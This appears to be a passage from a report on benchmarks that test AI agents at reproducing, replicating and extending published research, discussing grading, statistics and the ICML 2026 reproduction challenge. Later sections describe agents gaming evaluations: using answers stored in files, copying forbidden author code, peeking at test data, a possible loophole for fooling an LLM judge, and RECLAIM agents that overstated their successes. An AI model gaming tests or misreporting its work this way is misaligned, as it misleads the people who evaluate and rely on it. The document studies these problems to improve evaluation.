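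The grader also doesn't test whether the agent can interpret the results. An agent could pass the WinoDict task without noticing whether real words were harder to relearn than invented ones. In a RExBench version of the SharpZO extension, the instructions would specify which rival methods to retune, over which settings and with how many random seeds, and the grader would read the accuracies from a file. A pass would show that the agent can implement someone else's idea in someone else's code. That would be useful to a researcher who has more ideas than they have time to test. But Edwards and colleagues warn that even a high score would not be enough to show that an agent can write reliable research code on its own.

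### Leaving more of the design to the agent

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to plan more of the experiment. It has 461 tasks from 51 papers published in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The agent gets a research question, a high-level description of the method and the authors' repository, without the scripts that would reveal the solution. It may not open the paper. It has to decide what to vary and what to hold constant, write the missing code, run the experiment and state a conclusion.

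Kon and colleagues took the questions and correct answers in EXP-Bench from the papers, so by this report's definitions it is closer to a replication with part of the code supplied than to an extension. But the agent has to reconstruct the experiment's design as well as the program. A real extension also requires designing an experiment, which RExBench hardly tests.

An LLM judge scores the design, implementation and conclusion by the share of requirements each meets. The examiners also run many of the programs to see whether they work. The table gives the results, in percent, for the two agents Kon and colleagues rank highest, both run in OpenHands.

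| What the score covers | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Implementation | 20.3 | 35.0 |
| The program runs | 15.0 | 33.2 |
| The program runs and suits the experiment | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Conclusion | 21.0 | 13.4 |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all fully correct | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All fully correct, and the program runs | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 0.5% is two of the 420 tasks on which the examiners ran o3-mini's program. Even a good agent would score low on such a strict measure. A task has about 28 requirements on average, so an agent that met each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 5% of tasks perfectly.

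The scores for each stage are more informative because they show that the agents' difficulties started before they wrote any code. Both agents met fewer than a fifth of the design requirements. Some of the lost marks may be undeserved, since the judge compares each design with the published one and could mark down an alternative that would also have worked.

o3-mini's conclusions scored 21.0%, although it produced a suitable, working program only 2.9% of the time. Most of its correct conclusions therefore probably did not come from a sound experiment. The model may have guessed them from the question or known the published findings from its training. An agent in RExBench would get no credit for a guess like that, because it has to produce the numbers.

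All the models tested on EXP-Bench date from early 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. They are more useful for showing that a single score may not show whether an agent fails at planning, programming or drawing a conclusion.

### Beating a published score by any method

A benchmark can leave the whole method to the agent if it grades only the final score. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 90 tasks based on papers from *Nature Methods*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and other Nature-family journals. The tasks cover areas such as protein biology, molecular design and physical modelling. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method, and it cannot search the web. It has four hours and, on almost all tasks, one GPU. It can submit any number of answers, and after each one a scoring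 service reports how far that answer is from the published result.

Wang and colleagues measure that distance as a fraction of the published score. If the agent scores *m* and the paper reports *p*, the gap is

*g* = (*m* − *p*) / |*p*|

with the sign reversed for measures such as error, where lower is better. A paper with an accuracy of 0.70 and an agent with 0.77 would give *g* = 0.10. When a task has several datasets, *g* is the average over them. Wang and colleagues count *g* ≥ 0 as matching the published result and *g* > 0.1 as surpassing it.

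Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve agents in the study. It beat the published result on 16 of the 90 tasks (17.8%) and matched or beat it on 43 (47.8%). Its median gap was −0.007, so its typical result was just short of the paper's.

The 17.8% depends heavily on the 10% threshold. If a measure has a maximum of 1 and the paper reports 0.95, even a perfect score is only about 5% higher, so it counts as a match. This might explain the results on the benchmark's few relational reasoning tasks, where ten of the twelve agents matched the paper 60% of the time but none surpassed it on any task.

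To find out how agents reached their scores, Wang and colleagues classified the methods in 900 attempts by ten of the agents. Of these attempts, 32.2% matched or beat the paper. In 45.5% of the successes, the agent had recast the problem as standard supervised prediction, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. For example, if a paper models how genes influence one another to find those that drive cancer, an agent could instead treat each gene as a row in a table and train an ordinary classifier on the columns. Tuning, engineering and pretrained or larger models accounted for another 37.2% of the successes. Only 8.3% came from an alternative method based on scientific reasoning, and 9.0% from an approach in line with the paper's own.

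Wang and colleagues conclude that agents succeed more by translating problems into familiar forms than by scientific invention. Most of the papers in the benchmark also adapt established methods to a new scientific setting, so the agents differ less from the papers than this conclusion suggests. Choosing a suitable method is still a research skill, and NatureBench tests it while RExBench does not. A poor choice of method was the most common cause of failure, at 45.1%, while misunderstanding the task accounted for only 3.1%.

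An agent that has never seen a paper's idea can beat the paper's score without extending that idea. For example, an agent told only to beat SharpZO's 79.42% on EuroSAT could probably do so by tuning CLIP with backpropagation. SharpZO is meant for devices that cannot do backpropagation, so the higher score would not be evidence of an improvement to its approach. NatureBench can have the same problem because it ranks agents on one main measure for each dataset. Wang and colleagues note that some of the original methods have several aims, and that an agent can beat the published score by pursuing only one.

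A check by Wang and colleagues also suggests that reaching a score and following a method are separate abilities. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the original papers and told to reproduce their methods, it came within 5% of the published score or beat it on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers and free to use any method, the same model fully matched or beat the published score on 33. Having the method gave no visible advantage, possibly because some of the original methods need more computing than the benchmark allows.

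### Who supplies the hypothesis, the design and the criterion?

These tests differ mainly in how much of an extension somebody else has worked out before the agent starts. The most important parts are the hypothesis, the experimental design and the criterion of success. In a test like NatureBench, the agent forms its own hypothesis about which method will work.

Two other benchmarks belong on this scale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) surveys such tests, among them *MLRC-Bench*, in which agents propose and build methods for seven machine learning problems and are scored on their improvement over a supplied baseline. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), the agent has to produce an evaluation of AI systems that covers three kinds of ability, including coding. The agent decides where further testing would be most useful and works to a fixed deadline.

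| Task | Hypothesis | Design | Criterion of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RExBench | Experts | Experts, with the coding left to the agent | Match the experts' hidden results |
| EXP-Bench | The paper's question, with the agent's own prediction | Outline from the paper, details from the agent | Agree with the paper's design, code and conclusion |
| MLRC-Bench | The agent, for a set problem | The agent | Improve on a supplied baseline |
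| NatureBench | The agent, for a set problem | The agent | Match or beat the published score |
| EvalResearchBench | The agent, within set areas | The agent | The agent writes a test, and the examiners judge the test |
| Open-ended research | The agent | The agent | The agent proposes one, and other researchers decide whether to accept it |

Tasks lower in the table require the agent to contribute more and are harder to grade. RExBench can require particular numbers because the experts fixed the design. NatureBench can leave the design open because it fixed the measure, but its grading cannot distinguish developing the paper's idea from bypassing it. A benchmark that left both the design and the measure open would need someone to read and judge the work.

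Examiners let the agent set the criterion for judging the result less often than any other part of an extension, even though setting one is a large part of testing whether a published claim holds. In the SharpZO extension, the agent would have to decide in advance how large a lead over ZIP is enough. In RExBench, EXP-Bench and NatureBench, the equivalent decision is already made for the agent.

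## Can an agent tell whether a paper's claim is true?

An agent that reruns a paper's code and gets the published number has shown only that the code produces that number. A broader claim, such as SharpZO's claim to beat its rivals, can still be false. Rerunning the code also repeats any mistakes in it, such as merging two datasets wrongly.

A failed rebuild is ambiguous because the fault may lie with the paper or with the agent, as in the RECLAIM runs that used the right experiment but missed the target. How strongly a failure counts against the paper depends on how often the agent succeeds when the paper is right. Suppose a researcher thinks a published figure has an 80% chance of being right, and that no agent could recover a wrong one. If the agent recovers 15% of correct figures, roughly the best rate in RECLAIM for papers without code, then Bayes' rule gives the chance that the figure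 is right after the agent has failed:

0.80 × 0.85 / (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.77

The researcher has learned almost nothing. With an agent that recovers 90% of correct figures, the same calculation gives 0.29, so a failure would be good reason to doubt the paper.

### A data leak under three tests

Suppose that a paper presents a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and claims that it is right for 90% of new patients. The authors have 1,000 X-rays, two from each of 500 patients, and set aside 200 at random for testing. For about 80% of the test X-rays, the same patient's other X-ray is in the training set. This is a *data leak*, meaning that the program has information about the test cases that it would not have in real use. It can score well partly by matching features of a particular person's chest instead of detecting disease. Say it is right on 95% of X-rays from patients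 in the training set and on 70% of the others. Its accuracy in the test is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

but for new patients it is only 70%.

An agent that reruns the code gets 90%, because the script splits the X-rays in the same way.

An agent that rebuilds the program from the paper will repeat the leak if it splits the X-rays at random, as the paper describes, and it will get 90% again. If it follows better practice and keeps each patient's two X-rays on the same side of the split, it will get 70%. A grader who accepts only results within 5% of the published figure would pass the agent that repeated the mistake and fail the one that avoided it.

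The program's accuracy falls to 70% on X-rays from new patients, which exposes the problem. But if those patients come from another hospital, a different X-ray machine or a different mix of illnesses could also explain the fall. To find the cause, the agent could rerun the paper's code with only the split changed. If accuracy falls to 70% there too, the leak explains the difference.

An agent can also introduce its own data leak. Kasirzadeh reports in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* that two systems built to carry out whole research projects peeked at test data. An agent that did this while rebuilding a study could appear to confirm a false claim.

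### Papers chosen because they reproduce

CORE-Bench contains only papers whose results its builders had already reproduced. This makes the grading fair, because an agent's failure can't be blamed on the paper. But *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark therefore cannot test whether an agent would recognise a result that does not reproduce. An agent that correctly reported a negative finding would get no credit. If the X-ray study were in CORE-Bench, the answer marked correct would be 90%, and an agent that noticed the leak and reported 70% would fail.

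Benchmark builders could find doubtful claims in papers that other researchers have publicly contested. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should set up a track for refutations, lists prominent examples, including one that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022.

Some tests include negative cases. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, the agent rates 112 social science papers on a four-level scale from irreproducible to fully reproducible. It gets the original data and code, so it judges whether the published results follow from them, not whether the finding would hold elsewhere. The only negative cases in SocSci-Repro-Bench are the ten tasks with missing data. Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two papers known to reproduce imperfectly in their trial of people working with agents, and did not tell the participants which ones.

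### Thirty-nine claims, about half of which failed

Nguyen and colleagues built their benchmark to test new-data replication. Its 39 claims come from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which researchers tested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. For each claim, a human team wrote criteria for success in advance, typically a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and then ran the analysis on new data. Twenty claims met their criteria and 19 did not. An agent's verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the human team's.

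The work has three stages. In *extraction*, the agent reads the paper, records 24 pieces of information about the claim and the study, and searches the web for new data. In *generation*, it writes a plan and runs the analysis. In *interpretation*, it compares the output with the criteria and gives a verdict. After the search, Nguyen and colleagues give the agent the human team's data so that a failed search does not ruin the later stages. In the main experiment, they also give it the human team's code, which it must translate into Python if the code is in another language.

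The table gives the scores, in percent, of the two models with the most correct verdicts. The search row gives the share of studies for which the agent found every source the human team had used, counting only the 19 studies whose new data are on the web. An LLM judge scored all the other rows except the verdicts.

| Part of the task | Checkpoints | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information from the paper | 936 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
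| Finding all the new data | 86 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Planning the analysis | 1,170 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| Running the analysis | 390 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Interpreting the output | 507 | 91.3 | 94.5 |
| Verdict on the claim | 39 | 76.9 | 66.7 |

The models' search for data was by far the weakest part. Both models found every source for only three of the 19 studies, even though the grader was lenient enough to accept the US Census Bureau's home page in place of the page with the right dataset. GPT-5 found at least one source for 12 studies. It might sometimes have found other suitable data but received no credit because the human team had not used it. Still, an agent can't test a claim without data, so GPT-5 would probably have reached fewer correct verdicts if it had relied on its own search.

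GPT-5 got 30 of the 39 verdicts right. An agent that always answered "criteria met" would have got 20, and GPT-5-mini got 19. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy is wide, from about 62% to 87%, because there were so few claims. GPT-5 had working data and code from people who had already done the replication, so nine wrong verdicts is a lot.

Some of those errors would be hard to notice. In one run, an agent's translated program crashed because it had never loaded the dataset. The original code used data_clean_5pct.rds, but the agent fixed the crash by loading data_clean.rds from the same folder. The program then ran normally and produced the wrong conclusion. When GPT-5 had to write the analysis without the human team's code, its plans improved, perhaps because it spent more time exploring the data, but its verdicts agreed less often with the human verdicts.

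The stage scores are less reliable than the verdicts. With GPT-4o as the judge, o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on interpretation, but it got four more verdicts wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge instead, o3's interpretation score dropped from 94.5% to 72.1% and GPT-5's from 91.3% to 77.4%, putting GPT-5 ahead. A GPT-5 judge might favour GPT-5's work, but GPT-4o's judgements agreed only moderately with those of human graders. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so newer agents may do considerably better.

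An agent with a perfect score would agree with the human teams but could still be wrong about which claims are true, because a replication can miss a real effect. If half of 1,000 claims are true and each replication has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, 400 of the 500 true claims will pass and 100 will fail. A false claim has about a 2.5% chance of producing a significant effect in the right direction by luck, so about 12 of the 500 false claims will pass and 488 will fail. About 97% of the claims that pass are therefore true, but so are about 17% of those that fail. This makes a "criteria unmet" verdict weaker evidence than a "criteria met" verdict, and the gap is wider if the new sample is small.

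### Two thousand conference papers in 19 days

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge was far larger than ReplicatorBench, but nobody knew beforehand which claims were true. Hugging Face (2026), which hosts AI models and datasets, ran it with alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, from 15 July to 2 August. Anyone could pick papers accepted to ICML 2026, have a coding agent test their claims and publish the work in an online logbook.

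Hugging Face's scoring rules gave participants two points for either fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale, and none for anything else. An automated judge gave the verdicts. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed agents to attempt a rebuild if no code was available, run experiments at a substantial scale where feasible, and label smaller tests as toy.

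Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Many other claims remained undecided because materials were missing or the tests were too small.

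Some of the reported problems were confirmed, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. In some cases, a counterexample appeared only late in a run, so shorter experiments had missed it. But human reviewers found that some of the claimed falsifications were wrong. The organisers also contacted authors, who had confirmed several of the findings and begun making corrections by the time Abid wrote. To compete for the best falsification prize, entrants had to publish a full record of the agent's session, and the organisers checked the winning logbooks themselves.

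The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong. It comes from automated verdicts, and it counts a paper if even one claim was falsified or contested. Abid gives a total of 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper, and this probably counts a claim again whenever another participant tested it. If the agent and the judge together wrongly falsified just 2% of claims, independently and spread evenly over the papers, the share of papers with at least one false falsification would be

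1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.28

or 28%. Real errors would be more concentrated, which lowers that share, but a small error rate could still account for much of the 23%. Repeated testing also raises the 51%, since each new logbook is another chance to verify something.

ProCreations, a participant, posted about finishing second in the challenge, and a commenter replied with an unofficial analysis of the public logbooks. The commenter counted 405 claims that had been marked both verified and falsified, across 240 papers, which is close to Abid's 242. ProCreations had 267 falsifications, and in 142 of them another agent had marked exactly the same claim "verified".

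The commenter worked through one of these conflicts, over a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested it at exactly 2/3, using 60 widths, and found that it failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths and found that it held. That participant also saw a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion. If the failure at 2/3 is real, ProCreations is right, since one counterexample refutes a general statement. Deciding between them requires comparing the two experiments, but the judge graded each logbook separately.

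Some agents also ran experiments that had no bearing on the claim. One paper claimed that when a system drafts text quickly and then verifies it, the best draft length depends on how many requests it is handling. Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested this by having a model answer five maths problems. Correct answers averaged 173.7 words and incorrect ones 185.5. This is recorded in the logbook as "positively consistent" with the claim, though the test is labelled as toy. Five problems are too few, and even with 5,000, a difference in the length of finished answers would not be evidence about draft length.

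### Reproducing a result and finding its errors

If a study's code contains a mistake, an agent can reproduce the results without noticing it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to reproduce results separately from the ability to notice mistakes. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little human input.

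Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results from a social science article using its data and code, look for coding errors, and propose and carry out up to two *robustness checks*, which are reasonable changes to the analysis that test whether the finding depends on a particular choice. Every event included two studies with errors that the lead researchers knew about but had not made public, such as wrongly merged datasets or control variables that differed between the code and the article. A team could reproduce the results without fixing these errors.

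Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. Teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than AI-assisted teams. A benchmark that scored only reproduction would have shown little difference between working with ChatGPT and working without it, even though the difference in errors found matters most to someone deciding whether to believe the study.

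AI-led teams did worse than AI-assisted teams at all three tasks. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams*, they found 0.4 fewer major errors per team, and trailed by 25 percentage points in proposing thorough robustness checks and by 33 points in carrying them out.

These AI results are dated. The 37% comes from ChatGPT in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what AI can do. Claude Code has since reproduced 93% of the tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench, though with different papers and grading. That benchmark doesn't measure error detection, so it can't show whether that skill has improved as much. The study's design is still useful because the same teams do all three tasks on the same papers, which makes it possible to see whether the skills improve together.

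### Comparing a paper with its code

One kind of error is a mismatch between what a paper describes and what its code does. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether language models can find such mismatches. It includes 92 real ones from 72 papers, collected from complaints on GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work, and another 543 that GPT-5 created by altering the code of other projects. In one example, a paper describes a layer that multiplies its input by one computed value and adds another, but the code first squeezes both values into the range from 0 to 1, which limits what the layer can do.

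Each of the 22 models got the paper and the code and had to list the mismatches between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real ones (46.7%). Models had the most trouble when the code did something important that the paper left out. A model can check each step described in a paper against the code, but code also contains many harmless details that no paper would mention, so the model has to work out which omissions matter. Most models also did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training.

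Most of the mismatches that the stronger models reported were real. In a closer check of 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych combined the mismatches already in their dataset with those that three models had found, for a total of 129. GPT-5 found 66 of these with nine false alarms, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 53 with three. The true detection rates are probably lower, because the 129 exclude any mismatch that was never found.

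False alarms take up some of a reviewer's time, but missed mismatches can leave the reviewer wrongly reassured. Suppose half of all papers have one mismatch, and a model finds 46.7% of these mismatches and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong with a paper, the chance that the paper has a mismatch falls only from 50% to 35%.

The models in this test read the files but could not run anything. An agent that can run the program may notice more, as Muse Spark 1.2 did in RECLAIM when it found that a training script ignored one of its own settings. But comparing the paper with the code can't catch every error. In the X-ray study, the code makes a random split, as the paper describes, but the claim is still false.

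### What a reliable verdict would need

A test of judgement must include both true and false claims, and the agent must not know which are which. Existing designs differ in how well they meet these requirements.

| Design | Negative cases | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | None | Manual runs of the authors' code |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | Ten tasks with missing data | Manual checks of the materials |
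| REPRO-Bench | Papers below full reproducibility | Manual assessments |
| ReplicatorBench | 19 of 39 claims | Human replications on new data |
| ICML 2026 challenge | Unknown | None beforehand |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Two studies per event with known errors | Errors found in earlier work |
| SciCoQA | Every paper | Issue reports, reproduction studies and planted changes |

ReplicatorBench comes closest to testing whether an agent can judge a claim on new evidence, although the human teams had already chosen the claim, the data and usually the criteria. Brodeur and colleagues' design better tests whether an agent can find out why a result is wrong. SciCoQA has the opposite problem from CORE-Bench, since every paper in it has at least one mismatch. A model that reported mismatches everywhere would not be penalized in the main score, so the separate check for false alarms is needed. RExBench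 hides the correct numbers but doesn't require the agent to interpret them.

Agents also need to be able to say that the evidence is not good enough. ReplicatorBench counts an inconclusive verdict as wrong, and the ICML challenge gave it no points, so in both cases a guess could only help. Examiners could instead give one point for a correct verdict, none for "undecided" and take away *c* points for a wrong verdict. An agent that is right with probability *p* then gains on average from answering only if

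*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Examiners should also report false confirmations and false refutations separately, because a journal screening submissions and a company deciding whether to build on a method will weigh these errors differently.

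Before an agent reports that a claim has failed, it should show that its experiment could have supported the claim if it were true. In machine learning, this could mean first matching the paper's baseline result with the same program. In a social science replication, it means having a sample large enough to detect the effect.

Agreement between several agents is useful only if they could have made different mistakes. If three agents each have a 20% chance of wrongly confirming a claim, and their errors are independent, all three will do so less than 1% of the time. But if they all rerun the same faulty script, they will all be wrong. Three reruns of the X-ray study would each give 90%. One run with the patients properly separated, followed by a test on new patients from the same hospital, would be much better evidence about whether the program works.

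## How can an agent score well without the skill a task is meant to test?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. An agent built to get high scores may find a way to raise its score without the skill the test is meant to measure.

An agent without the tested skill can still score well by copying a forbidden answer, taking an easier path that the examiners left open by accident, or benefiting from a grader's mistake. The last two need not involve cheating. The opportunities differ between reproduction, replication and extension, mainly because the answer is in a different place in each.

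### Answers that are already in the files

In CORE-Bench Hard, the agent is supposed to run a paper's code and find the answer in the output. Nadgir and colleagues studied agents' logs and found that 20 of the 45 tasks allowed a shortcut, usually because the answer was stored in a file that came with the paper. One task was to report how many methodological counter-arguments researchers had made in defence of a disputed study. An agent could get the number by counting the TRUE values in one column of a data file. Another task was to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting library assigns colours.

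They also found 15 faulty tasks, four of which had a shortcut as well.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | 7 | The agent gives the exact value from a text file, but the answer key has the rounded value from a figure |
| Task nobody can solve reliably | 4 | The data were at a web address that no longer works |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for the accuracy on a test dataset without specifying which one |
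| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the key gives the lowest |

Shortcuts can raise a score and faults mostly lower it, so the original scores could have been too high or too low. An agent can run the code properly even when a shortcut exists, so the 20 is not a count of undeserved passes.

CORE-Bench's builders had run every paper three times by hand, but most of these problems came to light only when agents became good at the task. In 2024, agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions before they could reach a correct answer that the grader would wrongly reject. Failures were also too common to reveal problems with the tasks. An agent that scores 21% fails about 35 of 45 tasks, mostly through its own mistakes. At 78%, it fails only ten, few enough for a person to check each one. In one case, several agents failed a task without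 making any visible mistake. Nadgir and colleagues ran the paper's code twice more and found that the answer varied from run to run, although the three original runs had happened to agree.

CORE-Bench v1.1 removed 16 of the old tasks and edited 15. Its grading script also accepts tiny rounding differences, unrounded values and, for a few questions, more than one answer. But it kept tasks where an agent had run only the part of the code it needed, or had written a short script of its own, as long as the agent did the right computation. A pass on v1.1 therefore still doesn't prove that the agent ran the whole study.

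Scores stayed near the ceiling after these corrections, so the best agents evidently don't depend on the shortcuts. The comparison is a little imprecise because most of the agents tested on v1.1 are newer. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95.5% on the old version, after manual regrading, and 89.7% on the new one. That is a difference of about two tasks out of 39, which could easily be chance.

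Nadgir and colleagues warn that their search was not exhaustive. They used language models to flag suspicious behaviour in the logs, then checked the flagged cases and all the failures by hand. This method finds only the kinds of behaviour they thought to look for, and some problems appear only when a particular agent runs into them.

Developers can also raise an agent's score without improving the skill being tested. If they keep testing the agent on the same benchmark, they will adjust its prompts, time limits and error recovery to suit those tasks. Correcting the tasks doesn't prevent this. Testing the agent on new papers can reveal it, which is one reason for CORE-Bench OOD.

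### Code from somewhere else

The easiest way for an agent to avoid the work of a replication is to get the authors' code. Starace and colleagues forbade this in PaperBench and disqualified ten runs for breaking the rule: six by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. All three were among the weakest models in the test, so the violations had little to do with the high scores. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden addresses, so they would have missed a copy of the code at any other address.

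It would also miss code the model has memorized. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's papers, code or answers in a model's training data. The authors' code is online for almost all of the PaperBench papers. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for contamination to have affected the models they tested, but expected that it might affect later ones. The papers are from a 2024 conference, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, so both may well have been trained on the repositories. Some of the rise in PaperBench scores since 2025 could come from contamination.

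Remembering the code helps an agent less in a reproduction than in a replication, because in a reproduction it already has the code. Remembering a fix for a broken installation still saves time, and the agent could report a remembered result instead of running the code.

Examiners can check for remembered numbers by taking away an agent's tools and asking it to guess, as Ye and colleagues did with astrophysics papers. Code is harder to check because a model can use what it remembers without quoting it. Using papers published after the model's training ended is more reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that they can rebuild it every year from new conference papers. But the first set is older than the models they tested, and they acknowledge that their grading counts a memorised fix as a success. The risk is lower for papers whose authors never released code, since there is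 no official program to remember.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

An agent that writes all its own code may still get the wrong score because the judge misread that code. Starace and colleagues tested their judge on partial replications of five papers that people had already graded, and reported an F1 of 0.83.

F1 combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the items deserving a pass that the judge passes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

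F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 items deserve a pass and the judge passes 100, but only 83 of those deserve it. Precision and recall are both 0.83, and so is F1. F1 is useful when few items deserve a pass. If only 20% do, a judge that failed everything would be right 80% of the time but have zero recall. A judge that passed everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, for an F1 of 0.33.

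The PaperBench figure is an average over the five papers, and marking at random would have scored 0.49. The judge was least reliable on code items, with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results. Code items account for most of the points that agents earn, and PaperBench Code-Dev scores depend on them alone.

How much the judge's errors distort an agent's score depends on whether it wrongly passes work or wrongly fails it. If it misgraded 17% of correct items and 17% of incorrect ones, an agent that did nothing right would score 17%. As an agent, o3-mini averaged only 2.6%, so the judge must have wrongly passed very little in weak submissions, perhaps because they contained so little code. Long, plausible programs with subtle mistakes are probably harder to grade, and newer agents write more of them.

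The judge's view of a submission is also limited. If the code is too long to read in full, the judge reads only the files it ranks as most relevant. It always sees the README, where the agent could overstate how complete its program is. When it grades a result, it sees the output of the clean rerun but not the source code, so a program that wrote the paper's numbers to a file during the rerun could pass the result items. There is no sign that agents did this in 2025, when they earned almost no credit for results, but Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes. They leave it to future work to test judges on submissions designed to fool them.

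### Does the agent have to do it the authors' way?

A rubric can also be unfair even when the judge applies it perfectly. PaperBench's rubrics reflect choices that the papers' authors helped to make, so an agent may gain marks for conforming to those choices and lose marks for finding another sound route. For example, an agent whose program sorted rewards into 64 bins would fail the item that requires 32, even if the method worked just as well.

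The simplified rubric used earlier gives code a weight of 2 and execution and results a weight of 1 each. Suppose one agent implements the method in its own way and meets only half of the code requirements, but runs every experiment and matches every result. It scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. A second agent meets every code requirement and runs every experiment but matches none of the results. It scores (2 × 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, which is also 0.75. The first agent may have understood the method well enough to see which details didn't matter, but the rubric gives no credit for that.

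The main argument for detailed rubrics is that they make grading more objective. Two experts might disagree about whether a program captures a paper's idea, but they can easily agree on whether it uses 32 bins. Graders also compare everyone's work with the same list. Starace and colleagues present their rubrics as a way to turn a vague task into a well-defined one. They accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be "no less valid", so even if the marking isn't arbitrary, the choice of items partly is.

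Some conformity to the original method is also part of the task. SharpZO is meant to avoid backpropagation, so a rubric item could reasonably require using only forward passes. An item requiring a particular batch size would be harder to defend, unless the batch size affects the result. A good rubric has to distinguish the features that define a method from its authors' incidental choices, and the authors may not be the best people to do this, since they are used to those choices.

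In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues instead fix the result that the agent has to obtain and accept any faithful way of getting there, so a new strategy can score as highly as the one in the original paper. But someone still has to judge whether an unfamiliar program is faithful to the method. The altered versions of SharpZO showed that the number alone isn't enough to decide this.

Better judges might reduce the need to choose between these approaches. Starace and colleagues expect that a more reliable judge could work with broader requirements, which would leave agents more freedom. In a preliminary test, they merged the finer branches of a rubric and had the judge give each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. For one submission, this cut the cost of grading to a tenth and changed the accuracy only slightly, but it worked badly in some cases.

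### Tracing every number to a run

Agents in RECLAIM can choose how to reach a result, so grading must check that the result came from a real experiment. An LLM auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the agent's logs and files and treats its final report as unproven claims. It traces each number to the run that produced it and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. If the auditor can't settle a question from the logs, it can write a script to recompute the score from saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment.

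Violations that lead to an automatic zero include copying a number from the paper, writing the answer into the program as a constant, and reporting a substitute measurement as if it were the target. The auditor decides whether a violation is serious, and a separate program then sets the score, so the auditor can't give partial credit for a good explanation. Breaking these rules, or submitting a report that contradicted its own evidence, led to zeros for 55 attempts, compared with 73 that succeeded.

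The agents' own reports would have been a poor substitute for this audit. Agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, while the auditor confirmed 73 successes.

| Agent | Claimed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| All | 128 | 73 |

MiniMax-M2.7 claimed more than four times as many successes as the auditor confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, so no single correction would fix both agents' reports. Their own reports would make MiniMax-M2.7 look more than twice as successful as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although it was the weakest of the four agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have undercounted partly because 41 of the 400 attempts produced no readable verdict from the agent, and some of those may have succeeded.

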